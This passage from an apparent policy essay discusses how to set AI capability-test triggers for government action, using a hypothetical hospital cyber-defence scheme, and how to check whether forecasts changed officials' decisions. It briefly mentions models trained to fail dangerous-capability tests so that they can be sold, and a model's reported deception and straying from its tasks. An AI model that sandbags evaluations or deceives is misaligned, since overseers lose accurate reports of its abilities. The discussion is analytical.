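Test results give much less notice. In April 2026 a model first beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network, and by the start of December two models had beaten its hardest one. If the April result had triggered a law that takes 18 months to come into force, the law would apply from October 2027, ten months after the December result. For the law to be in force by December 2026, something would have had to trigger it in June 2025, when no model had beaten even the easier network.

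One remedy is to set the test threshold well below the dangerous level. Suppose the danger begins when models can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours. At the institute's slower estimate of progress, a doubling every eight months, task length grows nearly fivefold in 18 months, so the threshold should be about eight hours. At its faster estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, task length grows 14-fold, so the threshold should be just under three hours. Planners who are unsure which rate will hold should use the lower threshold if being late is much worse than being early. Even that may not be low enough, because models have already exceeded the faster trend once.

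The other remedy is to shorten the lead time. If setting up a new regulator would take 18 months, 12 of them spent hiring staff and writing rules, a legislature could pay for that work now, so that only six months of work would remain after the trigger.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, while safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do and whether those capabilities change the balance between attackers and defenders. Retraining still helps people if it starts late, whereas defences put in place after a hospital has been attacked do little for it.

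### A two-stage trigger for the health ministry

The health ministry could separate a cheap stage from an expensive one, as the Bangladesh scheme did. The numbers and rules in this table are invented.

| | Prepare | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast trigger | 5% chance of a major attack on hospitals in 2028 | 20% chance |
| Test trigger | Any model gets through a weakly defended test network | Any model gets through a hardened test network in at least half of 12 attempts |
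| Action | Survey hospital networks, choose contractors, train staff | Separate medical equipment from office computers, install offline backups |
| Time needed | Three months | Six months, or nine without preparation |
| Cost | £1 million | £20 million |
| False alarms tolerated | Up to 19 in 20 | Up to four in five |
| Money | Already in the ministry's budget | Set aside by the finance ministry |
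| Who acts | The ministry's head of cyber security, the same week | The minister, within seven days |
| Ends | After a year, unless renewed | When the work is complete |

Either trigger is enough to start a stage. The 20% comes from the ministry's cost-loss calculation, and the 5% is based on the value of preparation. Suppose the ministry has not prepared and does not get a clear forecast until June 2027, so it finishes hardening the networks three months into 2028. If an attack is equally likely at any time that year, the ministry would lose a quarter of the £100 million that hardening could save, or £25 million. Spending £1 million on preparation to avoid that loss is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 4%, provided that the ministry goes on to harden the networks.

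The ministry can test the table against the events of 2026. The April test result would have triggered preparation, which would have finished in July. The result published on 1 December would have triggered the main work, which would finish in June 2027. If downloadable models keep to their recent lag and match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and March 2027, the hospitals would be exposed for three to five months, or six to eight months without the preparation stage.

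So even this scheme would have been late, and the ministry should change it before adopting it. The ministry could start the main work at a lower test result, such as a single success on the hardened network. It could also ask testers to tell it privately as soon as a model passes. If the ministry had learned of GPT-6 Astra's ability when the model came out in September, it would have finished by March.

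### Where triggers go wrong

Test results often fall close to the threshold. A model that gets through the hardened network in five of 12 attempts has missed the threshold of one half, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The rule has to cover such results, or the people who least want to act will interpret them. For the cheap stage, the ministry could treat any doubtful result as a pass, as OpenAI did with Astra. For the £20 million stage, it could order more attempts, with a two-week deadline after which the result counts as a pass.

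A company can also move a threshold when a model reaches it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it must say so publicly. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the promise, reasoning that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. That argument may be right, but it was foreseeable in 2023, and it is hard for outsiders to plan around a promise that lapses when competition intensifies.

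Some revisions are justified, since people set the first thresholds knowing little about future models, and tests have errors that need correcting. The timing of a revision usually matters more than its content. A company could revise its thresholds once a year, apply each new version only to models it has not yet begun to train, and ask an outside evaluator to state whether the change weakens the rule. A government can do the same for its own triggers, because a finance minister short of money will also find reasons to raise a trigger from 20% to 30%.

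Once a test decides whether a company can sell a model, the company has a reason to train the model to get the result that allows the sale, even if that means failing a test of a dangerous ability. The test then becomes a poor guide to that ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the AI companies hold secret sets of test questions and keep developing new ones. Using several indicators also helps, but planners should be careful about requiring all of them before acting. The UN needed evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths before it could declare famine, which made the declaration hard to dispute but also delayed it. In the ministry's table, either a forecast or a test result is therefore enough to start the work.

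The most serious objection is that no list of triggers covers everything. A scheme built around hacking tests would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported faults were deception and straying from its tasks. Anthropic, which had dropped its promise to pause, briefly delayed its next model in November 2026 on its own judgement, without any trigger. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rules can also do harm when local conditions differ from the measurement. In Ceará, the state would not release seed to farmers even though their fields were wet.

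But donors were free to use their judgement in Somalia too, and they weighed each bulletin against their budgets, their careers and the war on terror. Seal and Bailey want agreed warnings to release money without a political decision. They admit that governments would resist losing that power, and suggest that donors at least publish guidelines on when they will pay, so that others can hold them to account.

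The health ministry could make the £1 million stage automatic, because a mistake there costs little. The £20 million stage would go ahead after seven days unless the minister refused in writing and published her reasons, so a warning could no longer lapse because she left it unanswered. She could still act without a trigger if her advisers noticed a danger that wasn't in the table.

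## Test whether the forecast changed a decision

Suppose the minister approves the £20 million after forecasters put the chance of a major attack at 30%. The forecasters will want to count that as a success, but she may have decided weeks earlier, when the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. To tell whether the forecast changed her decision, somebody has to know what she planned before she saw it.

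### Three senses of a good forecast

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It is consistent if it matches what the forecaster really believes. It has quality if it matches what happens, which is what people usually mean by accuracy. It has value if people who use it to make a decision end up better off.

A forecaster who privately thinks an attack is 30% likely but publishes 15% to avoid alarm has issued an inconsistent forecast, even if no attack comes and the lower figure scores better. Even a consistent and accurate forecast has no value to decision-makers if nobody reads it. Accuracy scores don't measure this because they only compare forecasts with events. Yet many forecasters implicitly assume that policymakers will use accurate forecasts once they are public, according to fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*.

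Meteorologists have known since the 1880s that a high score can hide a useless forecast. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

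A hypothetical railway can stop its trains for $1,000 and loses $20,000 if a tornado hits while they are running. If it follows Finley's forecasts, it stops the trains 100 times and is hit 23 times while they are running, at a total cost of $560,000. If it follows the more accurate forecast, it never stops the trains, and 51 tornadoes cost it $1,020,000. But if each stop cost $10,000, following Finley would cost $1,460,000, and the railway would do better to ignore his forecasts.

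The percentage of correct forecasts is a crude measure, but the same thing can happen with the average squared error, the score from the hospital example at the start. Suppose a ministry can protect any of ten hospital groups for £2 million each, and an attack on an unprotected group costs £10 million. The ministry's threshold for protecting a group is then a 20% chance of attack. Attackers hit two of the groups.

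| Forecast | Average squared error | Groups protected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% for all ten groups | 0.16 | None | £20 million |
| 55% for seven groups, including both that were hit, and 5% for three | 0.19 | Seven | £14 million |

The cautious forecaster was more accurate but cost the ministry £6 million more, because 15% is below the ministry's threshold for every group. Murphy warned that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality unless forecasters account for the several aspects of quality, which a single score cannot do.

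Even these calculations overstate the value of the forecasts, because they assume that the railway and the ministry always act on them correctly. *What is the true value of forecasts?* criticizes the standard models for the same reason. They describe perfectly rational users and don't estimate what real users gain, which has to be measured by experiment.

### How Telangana's farmers used a monsoon forecast

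Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, ran such an experiment in Telangana, a state in southern India where an early monsoon means a longer and usually better growing season. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a forecast of when the rains would start, 50 to be offered insurance against a late start, and 100 neither. They assigned whole villages and kept them some distance apart so that farmers in one group would not pass the forecast to farmers in another.

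The forecast came about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change crops. The researchers told farmers that it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the previous 50 years. Over 85% of the farmers offered the forecast accepted it.

Before giving anyone the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across the two-week periods of the local calendar to show when they thought the monsoon would come. They repeated the exercise about two weeks later. By then, farmers' expectations in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than those in the comparison villages.

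The forecast correctly predicted an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The changes below are relative to farmers who had similar initial expectations but did not get the forecast.

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast meant | Change in land cultivated | Change in spending on seed, labour and other inputs |
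|---|---|---|---|
| Early rain | A worse season | 22% less | 9% less (could be chance) |
| Average timing | No news | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late rain | A better season | 21% more | 31% more |

Farmers who had expected late rain were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. If the three groups were equal in size, the amount of land farmed fell by less than 2% on average. Someone who saw only that average would have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast, although about two-thirds of them belonged to groups that had changed their plans in opposite directions. The average in Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI dates could hide opposite reactions in the same way.

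Farm profits would have been an even worse guide. Heavy floods in July, unrelated to when the rains began, damaged many farms. Estimated profits were lower with the forecast in all three groups, though each difference could have been due to chance. Yet families in the forecast villages spent 7% more per person on food, and Burlig and colleagues found a small overall improvement in welfare. Aitken and colleagues argue that evaluators should check whether people who understood a forecast changed their decisions, because one season's results depend too much on luck.

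The trial covers one year. The forecast was right that year, and it came through a research institute that farmers already trusted. The researchers had planned to divide farmers into two groups by when they expected the monsoon, but switched to three because many expected it within the forecast's range of dates. Analyses that did not depend on the three groups gave similar results.

The beans are the most useful part of the design for an AI team. Before a briefing, the team could give an official ten counters to spread over the years in which a dangerous capability might arrive. An official who puts eight counters on 2027 should react differently to a median forecast of 2029 than an official who puts eight on "after 2030". An official who already expected 2029 may be right to change nothing.

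### Mayors who acted and cities that did not

Unlike a farmer deciding what to plant, a public official has to get an organisation to act. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether evidence can lead officials to do this in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. At a convention in 2016, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending such letters. In the comparison group 32% were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

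That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation raised use by only about four points. The mayors may also have responded to learning that the letters existed, or to an implied recommendation, rather than to the research findings. In a separate experiment with 764 officials, Hjort and colleagues measured beliefs directly. The officials gave more weight to larger studies of early-childhood programmes, but about a quarter did not change their estimates after learning a result.

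American cities made less use of evidence from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 cities had tested new wording or designs for letters and emails, such as those asking people to pay fines. The cities had helped design the messages, which were cheap, and had approved them before testing, but they later used the tested version in only 27% of cases.

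How well a message had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. They adopted 30% of those with a clear positive effect and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. Experts had predicted 47% and 11%, according to DellaVigna and colleagues' policy brief. Whether the city already sent a letter of that kind mattered far more. If it did, it adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases. If the trial had created a new letter, the city kept it in only 6 of 52 cases and otherwise usually sent nothing.

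Whether a city had an existing letter wasn't random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. But the gap was just as large between departments of the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia, since a department with a regular mailing only has to change the words, while one without has to find staff and fit the mailing into its routine. When asked what would help, city employees rated priority from their leaders highly and stronger evidence among the least helpful.

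Together, the two studies suggest briefing the person who can order one specific measure, and making that measure part of something the organisation already does. A hospital that renews its maintenance contract every April could add offline backups to the contract. If it has to set up a new "AI resilience programme" to get the backups, a better forecast probably won't persuade it to adopt them. Both studies concern cheap letters, though, and a £20 million project faces more obstacles.

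*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes an experiment in which more than 7,300 US state legislative offices received emails about AI policy, some containing a story and others expert information. Stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The experiment measured officials' attention, not their decisions. Similarly, an AI team that reports how many officials opened its forecast has not shown whether the forecast changed a decision.

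### A check that an AI team can run

A forecasting team could combine four checks. The sample sizes for the test and the exercise are rough calculations.

| Check | What to measure | How many | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | Whether readers can state the event, the period and the probability | 12 readers who did not help to write the forecast | Someone makes a mistake that would change the decision |
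| Decision log | What officials planned before the forecast and chose after it | Every decision the forecast was meant to inform | Officials cite the forecast only after deciding |
| Tabletop exercise | How much more often people act on a high forecast than on a low one | About 170 people | They act equally often on both |
| Review after each trigger | Whether the agreed action began on time, and why | Every trigger, and every near miss | Nobody with authority saw the forecast before the deadline |

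**The comprehension test** comes first because the other results mean little if readers misunderstood the forecast. Testing 12 readers is enough to catch common mistakes. If one reader in five would take "a major attack on hospitals" to mean an attack on a single hospital, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will make that mistake.

**The decision log** needs an entry before the official sees the forecast, as in Telangana. Memory is a poor substitute, since Tetlock warned at the event reported by Harvard Kennedy School that hindsight bias is common. The entry should record the official's own estimate, the current plan and the date. Someone other than the forecasters should keep the log, because they want to see their work used. Three invented entries show how it separates cases that would look alike in an annual report:

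| Decision | Before the forecast | Forecast seen | What happened | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden hospital networks | Minister estimates 10% and plans to refuse | 30%, on 8 December | She keeps the money available until the March update | Changed the decision |
| Train night staff | Security chief estimates 35% and plans to go ahead | 30%, on 8 December | The training goes ahead | Confirmed the plan |
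| Buy monitoring software | Ministry signs the contract on 2 December | 30%, on 8 December | A press release on 10 December cites the 30% | None on the decision |

The security chief's entry is not a failure, because a forecast of 2% might have stopped the training. But if all of a year's entries are confirmations, the forecasters are probably answering the wrong question.

**The tabletop exercise** compares versions of the briefing. Organisers give everyone the same imaginary ministry, which should spend money if the forecast is above 20%. They randomly assign each person the old or new wording and a forecast of 10% or 30%. The new wording passes if it widens the gap between the share of people who spend at 30% and the share who spend at 10%. Simply making more people spend is not enough, because at 10% they should keep the money. Suppose that with the old wording, 40% of people spend at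 the low forecast and 50% at the high one, and that with the new wording, 20% and 70% do. The gap has grown from 10 points to 50. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 40-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers need about 42 people for each of the four combinations, or roughly 170 in total. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about four times as many.

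Each person should write down a choice before any discussion, because six people who talk first may give only one independent answer. A ministry that can spare only 20 officials can still run the exercise to find out where people get stuck, but it should not claim to have shown which version is better.

Zelizer, who ran experiments in a southern US state legislature, found a way to learn more from a small group. He told the Niskanen Center that he had met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills, which gives up to 1,200 positions to compare. An AI team could similarly vary which of several upcoming decisions each official gets a forecast for, although answers from the same person are not fully independent.

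The review should take place within a month of each trigger. The reviewer asks the minister, her adviser and the finance official separately when they saw the forecast, what they would have done without it and what delayed them, then compares their answers with the log and dated drafts. The review should also cover forecasts that fell just short of a trigger, because a 19% forecast that led the ministry to save £20 million affected a decision too.

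When many organisations receive the same forecast, the team can also test whether it changes what they actually do. If it plans to send a monthly forecast to 100 hospital groups, it can start with a random 50 and add the rest three months later. Suppose 30% of groups without the forecast isolate their unpatched systems, and 60% of those with it do. Detecting that difference would take about 42 groups on each side, so 50 is enough. Detecting a rise of only ten points would take around 360 on each side. The team should not withhold an urgent warning from anyone for the sake of a trial, but it can still test different wordings.

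### What these checks can miss

A ministry makes few decisions as large as hardening its hospitals, so its log will be a small sample. If three of ten logged decisions changed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Several ministries could pool their logs if they used the same form. Even then, the count should not be the only measure, because one changed decision about £20 million of spending may justify a forecasting team that made no difference to the other nine.

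Some of the most important cases are hidden by secrecy, because a minister may act on a classified forecast without the forecasters ever hearing about it. An auditor with clearance could read the log and publish only the totals. Officials may also write less candidly if they expect the log to leak or be used against them. The ministry should therefore agree beforehand who can read it and keep it out of staff appraisals.

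A forecast can also affect a decision through people the log doesn't record. In Brazil, the session changed the beliefs of tax officials as well as those of the mayors who attended. A minister who has not read a forecast may still follow an adviser who has. Asking only the minister would miss this influence, but counting everyone who might have heard about the forecast would overstate it. In Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found no sign that the forecast had changed the beliefs of neighbours who had not received it.

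The hardest case to detect is an official who has already chosen and wants a forecast to justify the choice. She can write "undecided" in the log, or commission three forecasts and cite the one she likes. The reviewer can look for earlier budget requests and forecasts she commissioned but never mentioned. This use of forecasts is not always harmful, and in Ceará it helped officials defend drought relief against political interference. But the forecasters should not count it as a decision they changed.

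A forecast may change a decision for the worse. A badly calibrated forecast that frightens a ministry into spending £20 million would still pass any test of whether it changed a decision. So as well as keeping the log, the team has to keep scoring its forecasts for accuracy and comparing the probabilities it publishes with the ones its forecasters recorded privately.
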